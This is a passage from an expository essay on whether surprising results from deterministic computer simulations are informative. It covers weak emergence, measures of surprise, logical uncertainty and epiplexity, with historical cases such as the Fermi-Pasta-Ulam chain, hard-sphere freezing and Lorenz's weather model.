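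The proof also needs an infinite grid. A grid of 51 by 109 cells has 5,559 cells and therefore 2^5,559 possible states, so a run on it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat. In principle, someone could answer any question about its future by running it until it repeats. But the number of states has more than 1,600 digits, so knowing this is little help to the builder of a finite model.

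### Weak emergence

Bedau used the Game of Life to define what he calls weak emergence. A large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rules for the system's parts and the conditions acting on it from outside, "but only by simulation". His example is that the R-pentomino does not grow for ever. The rules for the parts are the rules for the birth and death of cells, and the only outside condition is the starting pattern. Some philosophers use "emergence" for wholes with causal powers that do not come from their parts. Bedau thinks this is uncomfortably like magic, and his definition does not require such powers, since the cells produce everything that happens in Life.

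A weakly emergent result need not surprise anyone. Bedau describes a model, devised by Norman Packard, of creatures that search a grid for food and pass on their search strategies with random mutations. Earlier runs had shown that the creatures did best when the mutation rate was just below the point where their genes became disordered. Bedau and a colleague then let the mutation rate evolve, expecting it to move towards that point, and it did. When they scrambled every creature's strategy at step 333,333, the rate rose while the population had to relearn everything, then fell, as they had expected. In Bedau's view, nobody could have derived these results without running the model, but the researchers could guess them by reasoning from earlier runs.

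It is disputed whether weak emergence is a fact about the system or about the methods we happen to have. Bedau says it is a fact about the system, because his definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. He argues that even a being that could calculate at enormous speed would have to simulate the R-pentomino, though it would finish sooner.

Bedau admits that he knows of no proof that the R-pentomino's fate requires simulation, but replies that a claim can have good empirical support without a proof. This support is real, but it is mainly that people have failed to find a shortcut, and the history of π shows that such evidence can mislead. Single cases are also a problem because, now that someone has run the R-pentomino, a program can store the number 1,103 and print it. Bedau can fairly answer that printing a number is not deriving it from the rules,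 but he must then say which short programs count as derivations. Zwirn's definition avoids this problem by covering all values of n at once, since no program can store infinitely many answers.

The philosopher Jessica Wilson has objected that weak emergence makes sense only as a claim about knowledge. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* tries to meet this objection by adding the condition that the large-scale states must be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a full list of the parts can capture them. A glider meets this condition because a few numbers give its position, direction and phase. The condition separates real patterns from clutter that is merely hard to derive. The revised account still requires proof that the patterns are hard to derive, and the condition does not supply it.

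Tabatabaei Ghomi raises a more damaging objection, that irreducibility rules out only perfect prediction, which scientists never ask for. Weather forecasters, for example, do well if they are usually about right. If a prediction has to be exact and hold for unlimited time, he argues, then everything in nature is unpredictable, and weak emergence doesn't distinguish some phenomena from others. If a rougher prediction will do, people may still be able to predict an irreducible system.

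Rougher predictions can be much easier to make. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who merged neighbouring cells of supposedly irreducible systems into larger ones. In some cases, including Rule 110, the coarser pattern followed a much simpler rule. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) makes the same point about gases. Nobody can follow every molecule in a room, but a one-line equation relates pressure, volume and temperature. On this view, when a process looks irreducible, people have failed to find the right variables. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) mentions work suggesting that irreducibility depends on how people represent a problem.

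Bedau reports that most random starting patterns in Life soon produce a glider, so someone who has watched many of them can make a good bet about the next one without running it, but they learned that regularity from earlier runs. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, also needed simulations when he tried to predict Life's large-scale behaviour with simple equations for averages. The equations worked once he had fitted them to simulation data, while a model that went directly from the rules for single cells to the large-scale behaviour failed. The builder of a new model has no earlier runs to learn from, and may not know which averages to take.

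The objections therefore limit Bedau's claim but do not refute it. Once the question and the required precision are fixed, whether a short derivation exists is a mathematical fact that does not depend on anyone's abilities. For the R-pentomino and Rule 30, however, the evidence so far is only about known methods. That is enough to explain why builders are surprised, because they cannot predict the outcome with a shortcut that nobody has found.

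Zwirn similarly treats irreducibility as the objective part of emergence and surprise as the subjective part, which comes from our inability to foresee the result of many steps. His example is Langton's ant, an imaginary ant that turns left or right according to the colour of the square it is on, changes that colour and moves forward one square. It wanders with no obvious order for roughly 10,000 steps, then repeats a 104-step pattern for ever, moving off in a straight line. A being that could run through thousands of steps in its head almost instantly would probably not find this surprising. But Zwirn adds that if its powers were finite, some longer process would exceed them and surprise it too.

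## Is the surprise a fact about the mind or about the evidence?

Zwirn's point about Langton's ant makes surprise look like a fact about the people who are surprised. But scientists who call a result surprising usually mean that others should take notice of it, not just that it startled them.

People use the word "surprise" for at least four things. Suppose an ecologist expects the insect population with a = 3.9 to settle near 0.744, but the run shows it crashing to 0.271. She may feel a jolt. Her expectation was wrong, whether or not she feels anything. Surprise may also be an appropriate reaction to the result, even if she doesn't have it. Finally, the result may give her a reason to change her beliefs. The jolt is a fact about her mind, but a reason to change her beliefs would have to come from evidence. It is unclear how the run can supply any evidence when its result already followed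 from what she had written down.

### What deserves surprise

*What Makes Something Surprising?*, by the philosophers Baras and Na'aman, asks when surprise is fitting, in the way that fear of a dangerous bear is fitting. They think a fact is surprising to someone only if that person did not expect it and had no good reason to expect it. In one of their examples, a person walking home on their birthday sees their friends' bicycles parked outside. If the person doesn't realize there is a party, it will surprise them, but their surprise will not be fitting, because they should have expected it. By this standard, Turing's surprise at his circuits was not fitting either, since he had only forgotten an assumption.

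Several philosophers have held that a surprising event must also be improbable. Baras and Na'aman reply that mathematical facts can be surprising too, although standard probability theory gives them a probability of 1. They give this example:

1/89 = 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0002 + 0.00003 + 0.000005 + 0.0000008 + …

In the Fibonacci series, which begins 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. Nobody knows everything that follows logically from what they know, so a person who has never seen this rule has no reason to expect it. A builder who has not yet run a model can be in the same position.

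Improbability is not enough for surprise either. A couple from Tennessee won $533 million in a lottery at odds of 292 million to one, but their names are no surprise to a stranger who knew that somebody would win. Nor is it surprising to count the leaves on a tree and get 10,581. If a machine prints twenty random digits, each possible string has a one in 10²⁰ chance of appearing, but most strings would surprise nobody.

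Baras and Na'aman think an unexpected fact must also be significant to be surprising. It can be significant because it affects something a person values, matters morally, gives them a reason to revise important beliefs, or forms a striking pattern. The lottery win is surprising to the couple's friends. It would also be surprising to strangers if Nostradamus had predicted it centuries earlier, because they would have to reconsider what people can foresee.

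On this account, what deserves surprise depends partly on what a person cares about. The psychologist Ruma Falk found that coincidences surprise people more when they happen to themselves than when they happen to others. Baras and Na'aman think this is generally fitting, because people's own coincidences tend to matter more to them, though some researchers call it a bias. If Baras and Na'aman are right, a builder who has spent years on a model may rightly be more surprised by its output than a visitor who had the same expectations. But the output is no stronger evidence for the builder, so even fitting surprise is a poor guide to how much a result should change anyone's beliefs.

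### Surprise as trouble making sense of something

In *Making Sense of Surprise*, Maguire, Maguire and Keane asked 84 students how likely rain was the next day and how surprising it would be. One description said only that it rains one day a week. Another forecast clear, sunny conditions for the next few days. On average, the students thought rain about equally likely in the two cases, at 15% and 16%, but on a seven-point scale of surprise they rated it 2.6 after the first description and 5.2 after the forecast.

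To explain this, the researchers propose that surprise reflects how hard it is to fit an event into one's picture of the situation. Rain fits easily into a week with one wet day. A missing car key is surprising until you realise you left it in the car.

Karl Teigen and Gideon Keren had earlier proposed that surprise depends on the contrast between what happens and what a person more strongly expected. They asked people about Erik, a runner with two laps to go. When Erik was second behind a single leader, people gave him a 37% chance of winning, against 14% when all the runners were in one group. Yet they rated a win as slightly more surprising in the first case, at 4.16 out of 5 against 3.96.

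Maguire and colleagues concede that the contrast theory can also explain their rain result. Another weakness is that they left out 23 students who had put the chance of rain above 20% when told that it rains one day a week, which helped to bring the two average probabilities together. Their later experiments are better evidence against the contrast theory. People found an unexpected outcome less surprising if the description included an event that made it possible, and differences in contrast were not associated with differences in surprise.

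If surprise is trouble making sense of something, it should fade once a person has an explanation, as Morgan's mere surprises do. The ecologist stops being surprised by the crash once she has traced it to crowding, but this does not show that she learned nothing from the run.

### Two measures

To measure surprise, researchers usually treat a person's beliefs as probabilities. The older of the two standard measures, surprisal, comes from Claude Shannon's theory of information. If someone gave a result the probability p, its surprisal for them is

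surprisal = log₂(1/p) = −log₂ p

and the unit is the bit. Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a random digit has log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, proposed measuring how much a result changes someone's beliefs, however rare the result is. Write P(h) for the probability of a hypothesis h before the result, and P(h | result) for its probability afterwards. Then

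Bayesian surprise = the sum, over all hypotheses h, of P(h | result) · log₂ [P(h | result) / P(h)]

Statisticians call this the divergence of the later beliefs from the earlier ones. It is zero if the result doesn't change the beliefs. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Itti and Baldi described it as the only consistent definition of surprise under minimal assumptions.

The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that a machine prints random digits, and allows a 0.1% chance that it is stuck and will repeat one randomly chosen digit forever. The machine then prints twenty digits.

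| | A jumbled string | Twenty sevens |
|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | about 1 in 10²⁰ | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Surprisal | 66.4 bits | 13.3 bits |
| Later probability that the machine is stuck | 0 | almost 1 |
| Bayesian surprise | 0.001 bits | 10.0 bits |

The sevens have lower surprisal than the jumbled string because a stuck machine would print them one time in ten. Yet most people would find the sevens far more surprising. Bayesian surprise is also higher for the sevens, because they show that the machine is almost certainly stuck, whereas the jumbled string only confirms what the person already believed.

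Bayesian surprise does not cover everything that people find surprising. Someone certain that a coin is fair will stay certain if it lands heads 92 times in a row, so the run has no Bayesian surprise about the coin's fairness. The philosopher Martin Smith argued that it would be irrational to be surprised by the run. Baras and Na'aman think surprise would be fitting, because the sequence is both unexpected and striking. But the measure has an advantage for the question of evidence, because it excludes patterns from which nobody learns anything.

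The answer also depends on which hypotheses go into the sum. The ecologist may not change any belief about insects on learning that the population in season 5 is 0.271 rather than 0.268, but may change those beliefs a lot on learning that a population can keep fluctuating even when its surroundings stay the same.

### A distant digit of π

Both measures work poorly for calculations. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program you know but whose output you don't. You might be unsure of the output because a coin toss you didn't see determines the input, or because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even and you haven't done the calculation. You can work out the digit by thinking alone, but not how the coin landed. Uncertainty about what follows from things you already know is called logical uncertainty.

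A person who has not done the calculation might reasonably give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 1/10. Learning the digit then has a surprisal of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The Bayesian surprise is also 3.3 bits if the hypotheses are the ten possible digits, because the probability of one of them rises from 1/10 to 1. A logically omniscient reasoner already gave the right digit a probability of 1, so both measures are log₂ 1, or zero bits.

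Standard probability theory describes the omniscient reasoner. One of its axioms, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, gives every logical truth a probability of 1. The axioms also imply that a statement is never more probable than its consequences. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, that follows from ordinary arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

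By the same argument, the ecologist should have been certain of the crash to 0.271 before her run, so the run gives her zero bits of information.

This is the scandal of deduction again, in numerical form. If the theory correctly describes what people ought to believe, no deterministic calculation is informative, and anyone who learns from a run fell short of that standard beforehand. If runs are informative, people need another account of what they should believe before they do a calculation. Dropping the axiom is not enough, because people could then believe whatever they liked. Garrabrant and colleagues would be suspicious of someone who was almost sure, for no reason, that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π was a 9.

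### Probabilities for people who have not finished thinking

The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950, and he proposed a looser standard for limited reasoners. He later wrote about "dynamic" probabilities, which change through thought alone. For example, a chess player's estimate of the chance of winning can change as the player thinks between moves.

The usual argument for omniscience is about betting. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7, and you give this a probability of 1/10. You should then be willing to sell, for 11 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. Anyone who has done the calculation can buy it, and you will lose 89 cents whatever else happens. On this argument, your probability is irrational because it exposes you to a certain loss.

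In 1967 Ian Hacking found a gap in this argument. You lose in every logically possible world, but you cannot yet tell which worlds those are. A world in which the digit is a 4 is impossible, but you have not ruled it out, and in that world you keep the 11 cents. Hacking called worlds you have not ruled out personally possible. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) develops his idea. For Pettigrew, being rational means doing the best you can with limited resources, judged from your own limited perspective. Your probabilities are therefore irrational only if they make you lose in every personally possible world.

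On this view, a calculation can teach people something in much the same way as an observation. Pettigrew argues that both reduce the number of worlds a person has to take seriously. Looking at a coin rules out one of two possibilities, and working out the digit rules out nine of ten.

A critic may object that this excuses laziness, since people who never think will never rule anything out. Pettigrew answers with Good's theorem, which shows that people should expect free information to improve their later decisions, or at least not worsen them. Calculation takes time and effort, so people ought to do it when the expected benefit outweighs them. Suppose someone offers you $10 for saying correctly whether the digit is odd or even. A guess is worth $5 on average and the right answer is worth $10, so the calculation is worth doing if you value the time and effort at less than $5.

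Turing's surprises differ from those of a careful builder in that he could have avoided them with little effort. A critic can fairly blame him for his mistake about the circuit, but nobody could have blamed Conway for failing to foresee the fate of the R-pentomino.

### Logical induction

Hacking's standard allows the ecologist to be unsure of her model's outcome, but sets few limits on how confident she can be. Someone who hasn't ruled out any digit can assign a probability of 1/10 or 9/10 to the digit being 9 without facing a certain loss. Garrabrant and colleagues tried to find a stricter standard, under which reasoners must also learn from patterns in calculations already done.

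"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Prices can change every day, while a slow process of deduction proves more theorems and so settles some of the bets. Each trader buys and sells shares by following a strategy that a computer can work out in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

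To see how this rules out bad probabilities, suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 20 cents for one distant digit after another. If sevens make up a tenth of the digits, a trader who sold one share for each digit would take in 20 cents a share and pay out 10 cents on average, so the profits would grow without limit. At a price of 5 cents, another trader could profit without limit by buying. So if no efficient strategy can predict the digits, the price must approach 10 cents. This justifies the one-in-ten probability that the original example assumed.

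Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that satisfies the criterion, and proved that any prices that satisfy it have several other good properties. In the long run the prices, treated as probabilities, become logically consistent. They also come to reflect patterns well before anyone has proved the individual cases. For example, if a program only ever produces outputs within a certain range, the prices will come to reflect that before each run has finished. Bedau made informal guesses of this kind when he used earlier runs of Packard's model to predict a new one.

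Some questions about a model may never have a proof either way, such as whether a certain pattern in the Game of Life grows for ever. A simple bet on whether someone will prove the answer would then never pay out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that *Logical Induction* avoids this problem by valuing a trader's shares in every assignment of truth and falsehood that fits the theorems proved so far. If someone has proved that two statements cannot both be true, a trader who holds one share in each can get at most $1. Statements that nobody can ever prove or disprove may therefore still have sensible probabilities.

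The criterion is much less help with a single run. Its inventors call the algorithm impractical, and its guarantees concern what happens as the number of days grows without limit, so changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether the criterion holds. It therefore cannot show that the ecologist's confidence was unreasonable on the morning she ran her model. But it does show that someone can be unsure of the results of calculations and still meet a demanding standard of rationality, which the defenders of omniscience had put in doubt.

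### Information for observers with limited time

Classical information theory has the same problem as classical probability, because it implies that a deterministic calculation cannot produce more information than its input contains. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this fits badly with AlphaZero, which learned to play chess better than any human from little more than the rules. They attribute the mismatch to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power.

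In 2020, Xu and colleagues proposed an earlier measure as part of a theory of "usable information". It removes this assumption by considering only the predictions that a limited observer can make. Processing can then increase the information an observer has, as when someone decodes a message. Finzi and colleagues object that this measure limits the time an observer can spend using a prediction method but not the time spent finding it. The measure also covers only what remains unpredictable, whereas they want to measure what an observer can learn.

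They consider all programs that assign probabilities to possible data and finish within a fixed time. From these they choose the program that makes the following total as small as possible:

length of the program + expected surprisal of the data under the program

The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer with that much time can find. The expected surprisal is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

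Pseudorandom generators show how a calculation can increase this apparent randomness. They stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. If a generator turns 256 random bits into a million, the output contains at most 256 bits of information by the classical measure, because an observer with unlimited time could try every seed. Finzi and colleagues proved that for observers limited to efficient methods, the time-bounded entropy is close to the full length of the output. The theorem concerns what happens as seeds get longer, so these figures are only an illustration. It also assumes that such generators exist, which nobody has proved.

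This result is about observers who lack the seed, so it does not yet apply to a model's builder, who has both the seed and the program. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, makes a similar point about simulators that banks might use to study crises. A learner who sees only a deterministic simulator's output can learn from it, but if the learner also gets the code, the epiplexity of that output can collapse.

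Whether it collapses depends on whether the learner has enough time to run the code. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues gave neural networks random starting rows and trained them to predict the row that a simple rule would produce 48 steps later. The networks soon learned to predict Rule 15, whose behaviour is periodic, but made no progress on Rule 30. On Rule 54, which produces moving patterns like the gliders in Life, they kept improving with more computing power.

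The researchers then compared networks that had to give the final row of Rule 54 directly with networks that could work through the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct networks did better, apparently by learning many facts about the moving patterns and their collisions. Above a certain threshold of computing power, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. The researchers think these networks had learned the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly. An observer with less time may thus need to know more about the same data than one with enough time to simulate them.

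These networks had to learn the rule, whereas a builder knows it from the start. Finzi and colleagues' discussion of the Game of Life comes closer to the builder's position. Two observers may know the rule for a single step, but only one may have time to apply it a thousand times. The other has to learn about gliders and blocks to predict anything that far ahead. The researchers have not proved that Life meets their formal definition of this kind of emergence, but the example fits the builder well. Before the run, she is the observer with less time. The computer then gives her the result of the steps she could not carry out herself.

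### A limit that every reasoner shares

If some processes are computationally irreducible, every physically possible reasoner faces the same limit in predicting their outcomes as a person who lacks the time to work them out. This shared limit may seem a better reason to call an outcome informative than one person's lack of time. Philosophers could still disagree about whether surprise at the outcome is merely psychological.

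Pettigrew's account gives good reason to say that the surprise is a fact about the mind. He argues that reasoners with no limits on computing or memory should be logically omniscient, because calculation would take them no effort. Observation would still take effort, so they need not know every fact about the world. This difference between logic and observation holds however many reasoners fall short of the ideal. If everyone in a village forgot what was in the parish register, rereading it might surprise them all, but the register would contain nothing new. Parke makes a related complaint, that surprise depends on what researchers already know.

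Defenders of the other answer can say that evidence is supposed to guide belief, and that no possible reasoner can follow guidance that requires unlimited computing. Finzi and colleagues argue this way about data from nature. A short program that simulated the basic laws of physics might in principle reproduce such data, but they think the computation is probably beyond "any physically realizable observer". They conclude that, for all practical purposes, we have to treat the data as rich in structure.

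They can also argue that the appeal to an ideal reasoner would make the surprise of ordinary experiments merely psychological too. If the world is deterministic, a being that knew all its laws and its exact state at one moment could work out every later event, so it would have got zero bits from Michelson and Morley's experiment. The physicists did not have that being's knowledge, so nobody concludes that their surprise was merely psychological. Surprisal always depends on the reasoner's resources, and computing time seems as relevant as knowledge.

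The reply is that the physicists lacked facts about the world that no amount of thought would have supplied. A person alone in a locked room with unlimited time could work out the 87,653rd digit of π but not how a coin landed outside. Simulation and experiment do differ in where their information comes from, and Beisbart's argument about over-control relies on something like this difference. But it does not show that the person in the room learns nothing by finishing the calculation.

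The jolt of surprise can be called "merely psychological" because it varies with mood and attention. The 3.3 bits measure how informative the result is, which does not depend on anyone's feelings once we specify what a reasoner knows, how much computing they can do and what standard their probabilities must meet. A run can therefore give its builder a good reason to change her beliefs, even though an ideal reasoner would not have needed the run.

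This conclusion does not depend on irreducibility. If a process is irreducible, people cannot know its outcome without doing the computation, but running the model does that computation. The beliefs discussed so far are about the model, but an unexpected result may also give people reason to re-examine their beliefs about the target, which Currie calls productive surprise. Whether the ecologist should change her mind about real insects depends on how well her model represents them, which she cannot calculate from its rules.

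## Simulations that showed something nobody had expected

Unexpected simulation results have more than once changed physicists' minds about part of the world or about one of their own theories. In the five cases below, the builders had written down every rule and had good reason to trust them. The cases differ in how long an explanation took. Physicists could explain the freezing spheres and the gold wire with ideas they already had. Edward Lorenz's weather model showed an effect that mathematicians had described decades earlier, though few meteorologists had taken notice. Relativists needed about two years to explain Matthew Choptuik's collapsing field, using ideas from the study of freezing and boiling. Explaining the vibrating chain took ten years and required a new concept, the soliton.

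### The chain that returned to its start

In the early 1950s, Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam used one of the first electronic computers, the MANIAC at Los Alamos, to study a vibrating string with fixed ends. They modelled the string as a row of up to 64 points, each pulling on its two neighbours (*Studies of Nonlinear Problems. I*, 1955). Mary Tsingou wrote and ran the program. They thanked her in a footnote to the report, and Dauxois (2008) argued in *Fermi, Pasta, Ulam, and a mysterious lady* that she deserved much more credit.

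If x(i) is the distance of point i from its resting place, one version of the rule is

acceleration of point i = [x(i+1) + x(i−1) − 2x(i)] + α · {[x(i+1) − x(i)]² − [x(i) − x(i−1)]²}

The first bracket describes ordinary springs, which pull in proportion to how far they are stretched. The rest is a small extra force, whose strength depends on the constant α. The builders kept this extra force to roughly a tenth of the ordinary force even when the string was furthest from its resting position.

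Any shape of the string is a sum of simple waves called modes. The first mode is a single arch, the second has one arch up and one down, and so on. With ordinary springs alone, energy that starts in one mode stays there forever. The extra force lets the modes exchange energy. Statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of matter by averaging over the possible states of its particles, suggested that the modes would end up with equal shares. In a chain with 32 modes, each would then hold about 3% of the energy. Fermi had argued in 1923 that almost any extra force would be enough to cause this. The three physicists were so sure of the outcome that their stated aim was to measure how quickly it happened.

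They started the string at rest in the shape of the first mode. As expected, energy moved into the second mode and then the third, but then the gradual sharing stopped. At one point the second mode had more energy than all the others together, and later the third mode had the most. Only the first few modes exchanged energy in this way. Eventually the first mode's energy returned to within 1% of its original value.

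Fermi and colleagues checked in two ways whether their computing method had produced this result. The total energy should stay constant, and it did. They also ran the chain with ordinary springs alone, for which they knew the right answer, and the program was still correct to within about 1% after 10,000 steps. They got the same kind of result with two other forms of the extra force. Years later, James Tuck and Tsingou ran the chain for much longer and found that the returns to the start became less exact for a while and then improved again, so the energy was not just leaking away a little more each time.

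Fermi and colleagues could not explain the result. They noted that energy passes back and forth between the two parts of a compound pendulum in a similar way, but they had not expected this in a system with 16 or more moving parts. They conjectured that systems with nearly proportional forces might have something like stable states.

The explanation came from Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal in 1965. They treated the chain as a continuous string and followed waves travelling in one direction. Such waves approximately obey an equation that Korteweg and de Vries had published in 1895 for water in a shallow channel:

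∂u/∂t + u · ∂u/∂x + δ² · ∂³u/∂x³ = 0

Here u is the height of the wave. The second term makes the high parts of the wave travel faster than the low parts, so its front steepens. The third term makes short ripples travel at a different speed from long ones, which spreads the wave out and stops it from breaking.

Zabusky and Kruskal ran this equation on a computer, starting from a smooth wave on a ring. The wave steepened and split into a row of pulses, with the taller ones moving faster. When one pulse overtook another, both came out with their old height and speed, only slightly displaced. Zabusky and Kruskal called these pulses solitons. Because the solitons keep their speeds as they circle the ring, their positions nearly recreate the starting wave from time to time, which is why the energy in the chain returned to the first mode.

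People had known of single pulses like these since the engineer John Scott Russell followed one along a canal in 1834. But nobody knew that they survive collisions until Zabusky and Kruskal found this in another simulation. A method for solving the equation exactly followed in 1967.

In the same year, Morikazu Toda devised a chain with a slightly different force, in which energy can never spread evenly because the motion conserves too many quantities. When the displacements are small, the Los Alamos chain behaves almost like Toda's, and the difference matters only after a very long time. Miguel Onorato and colleagues concluded in 2015 that short chains with a weak extra force do eventually share their energy equally, after a time proportional to 1/ε⁸, where ε is the strength of that force. Halving ε makes this time 256 times longer. Felix Izrailev and Boris Chirikov had already argued in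 1966 that a strong extra force spreads the energy quickly. So the energy probably does end up evenly spread, as originally expected, but it can take far longer than expected.

Experimenters have since seen similar returns in electrical circuits, water waves and light in optical fibres. Those systems follow related equations rather than the chain's rule. The experiments show that this kind of behaviour occurs in nature, but not that atoms in a crystal behave like the 1955 chain.

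### Spheres that freeze without attracting one another

Ordinary solids seem to hold together because their atoms attract one another. A hard sphere is an imaginary particle that doesn't attract other spheres and can't overlap with them. According to Royall, Charbonneau and colleagues (2023), in *Colloidal Hard Spheres*, the chemist John Kirkwood suggested in 1939 that a dense fluid of hard spheres would still turn into a crystal, and he and Elizabeth Monroe soon supported the idea with calculations. But the calculations relied on an approximation that nobody had justified.

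The chemist Joseph Mayer gave the argument on the other side in a conference report, *The Varenna Conference on Simple Liquids*. He explained that in a box slightly larger than the tightest possible packing needs, whole layers of hard spheres could slide over one another without any input of energy. This would destroy the long-range order that keeps a crystal's layers in line over great distances. A crystal could therefore exist only at the tightest packing, so the transition "just isn't there". Mayer knew of contrary evidence from soft particles. Helium still crystallises under pressure at sixteen times the temperature above which it can no longer form a liquid, where the attraction between its atoms hardly matters.

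At a meeting in January 1957, the physicist George Uhlenbeck asked for a show of hands on whether hard spheres have a transition between fluid and solid. The vote split evenly, as one in Seattle had the previous autumn, according to Hoover and Hoover (2020) in *From Hard Spheres and Cubes to Nonequilibrium Maps*. So about half of these physicists expected what the computer was about to show. Berni Alder, who ran the simulation with Tom Wainwright, was one of them. He had studied the question for his doctorate under Kirkwood, and Battimelli and colleagues (2020) say in *The Origins of Simulation* that he was convinced the transition was real.

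Alder and Wainwright (1957), in *Phase Transition for a Hard Sphere System*, simulated 32 or 108 spheres in a box. A sphere that left through one side came back through the opposite side, which avoided the effects of walls. Their program moved every sphere in a straight line until two collided, calculated their new velocities from Newton's laws, and looked for the next collision. Each run began with the spheres arranged as a crystal and moving in random directions. A computer of the time could calculate about 7,000 collisions an hour for 32 spheres.

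At intermediate densities, the spheres could have two quite different pressures at the same volume. At the lower pressure, each sphere stayed in the small space between its neighbours, as in a solid. At the higher pressure, the spheres changed places, as in a fluid. The runs jumped suddenly from the first state to the second, after very different numbers of collisions:

| Volume (tightest packing = 1) | Collisions before the first jump, 32 spheres |
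|---|---|
| 1.60 | 5,000 |
| 1.55 | 25,000 |
| 1.54 | 400 |
| 1.535 | 7,000 |
| 1.53 | 75,000 |
| 1.525 | 95,000 |
| 1.50 | no jump in 50,000 |

Alder and Wainwright mostly saw crystals melt. The spheres briefly returned to the ordered state several times, but only at a volume of 1.525. They thought their samples were too small for solid and fluid to exist side by side, and claimed only that the results strongly indicated a transition.

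In *Preliminary Results from a Recalculation of the Monte Carlo Equation of State* (1957), William Wood and Jack Jacobson checked the result with a different method. Their program ignored velocities, moved spheres at random, rejected any move that made two of them overlap, and averaged over the resulting arrangements. They found the same two states at nearly the same pressures. They also explained why Marshall and Arianna Rosenbluth had missed the transition when they used this method in 1954. The Rosenbluths' runs had been too short, and they had worked mostly with 256 spheres, which need more computing time than 32. Their case shows that builders can run a model and still not learn what follows from it.

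The explanation is entropy, which measures how many arrangements are available to a system. Hard spheres cannot lower their energy by moving closer together, so they settle into the state with the most arrangements. Disordered spheres jam when they fill about 64% of the space, whereas a crystal can fill 74%. At 60%, disordered spheres are nearly stuck, but spheres in a crystal still have room to move, so the crystal allows more arrangements.

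Nothing in this explanation was new in 1957, since entropy had been part of physics for decades. Even so, researchers still study Frenkel's entropy-exchange mechanism. *Frenkel's entropy-exchange mechanism in monodisperse, nearly hard-sphere colloids* (2025) says that physicists at the time understood the effect to be real but had no mechanism for it. But Uhlenbeck's votes suggest that many did not yet accept even the effect. Mayer accepted it after seeing the computer results, but he thought the dense state, which is in fact a crystal, could hardly have long-range order and must be more like a liquid.

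According to the modern values given by Royall and colleagues, the fluid begins to freeze when the spheres fill about 49.2% of the space, and the crystal begins to melt when they fill about 54.3%. Between these values, fluid and crystal coexist. The 49.2% figure corresponds to a volume of about 1.505 in the table, so every crystal that melted was in a box too large for a stable crystal, and the one that survived was in a box just small enough.

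Laboratory confirmation came in 1986, when Peter Pusey and Bill van Megen suspended tiny plastic spheres in a liquid. The spheres in the denser samples formed crystals within days. Pusey and van Megen worked out the samples' effective densities partly from the point at which the samples began to freeze, so the experiment is better evidence that such spheres freeze than of the exact density at which they do.

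### Lorenz's second run

Around 1960, Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was running a model of the weather with twelve variables. He wanted artificial weather that never repeated itself, to test a statistical method of forecasting. In his book *The Essence of Chaos* (1993), he recalls deciding to look at part of a run in more detail. He typed in a line of numbers the computer had printed earlier, set the computer running again and went for coffee.

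Lorenz expected to get the same weather as before, since the model and the computer were the same. When he came back an hour later, the computer had simulated about two months of weather, and the numbers looked nothing like the old ones. He suspected a faulty vacuum tube. But when he compared the two printouts, he saw that they had diverged gradually, with no sudden break. The numbers agreed at first, then differed in the last decimal place, then in the one before it. The differences doubled about every four simulated days.

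The computer had stored about six decimal places but printed only three, so Lorenz had restarted it with rounded values. The rounding error in each value was at most 0.0005. An error of that size doubles every four days and reaches about 1 after eleven doublings, or 44 days. This fits Lorenz's recollection that all resemblance disappeared in the second month.

A process is sensitive to starting values if two runs that start almost the same eventually become no more alike than two that start far apart. The insect model has this property when a is 3.9. The table compares the earlier run with one that starts 0.001 higher.

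| Season | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.100 | 0.387 | 0.271 | 0.690 | 0.538 |
| Second run | 0.101 | 0.376 | 0.304 | 0.562 | 0.150 |

With a = 2, both starting populations would settle at 0.5. Even when the outcome is sensitive to the starting population, the same numbers still give the same run, so the outcome is not random. But an ecologist who can measure the population only to the nearest hundredth cannot use the model to predict season 9.

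Lorenz looked for the simplest model with this behaviour. Barry Saltzman had been simulating a layer of fluid heated from below, and in some of his runs all but three of the variables died away while those three kept fluctuating irregularly. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, kept only the three:

- dX/dt = 10(Y − X)
- dY/dt = 28X − Y − XZ
- dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

X measures how strongly the fluid circulates, and its sign gives the direction. Y measures the temperature difference between the rising and sinking fluid, and Z measures how far the temperature departs from a steady change with height. The number 28 represents the strength of the heating.

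The heating in Lorenz's model is constant. Constant driving produces a constant response in systems whose equations contain no products such as XZ, so some people had attributed irregular flow to irregular driving. Algebra gives two steady circulations in the model, one in each direction, with X and Y both at 8.49 or both at −8.49 and Z at 27. Both become unstable once the heating exceeds 24.74, and Lorenz could not work out from the algebra what the fluid would do then.

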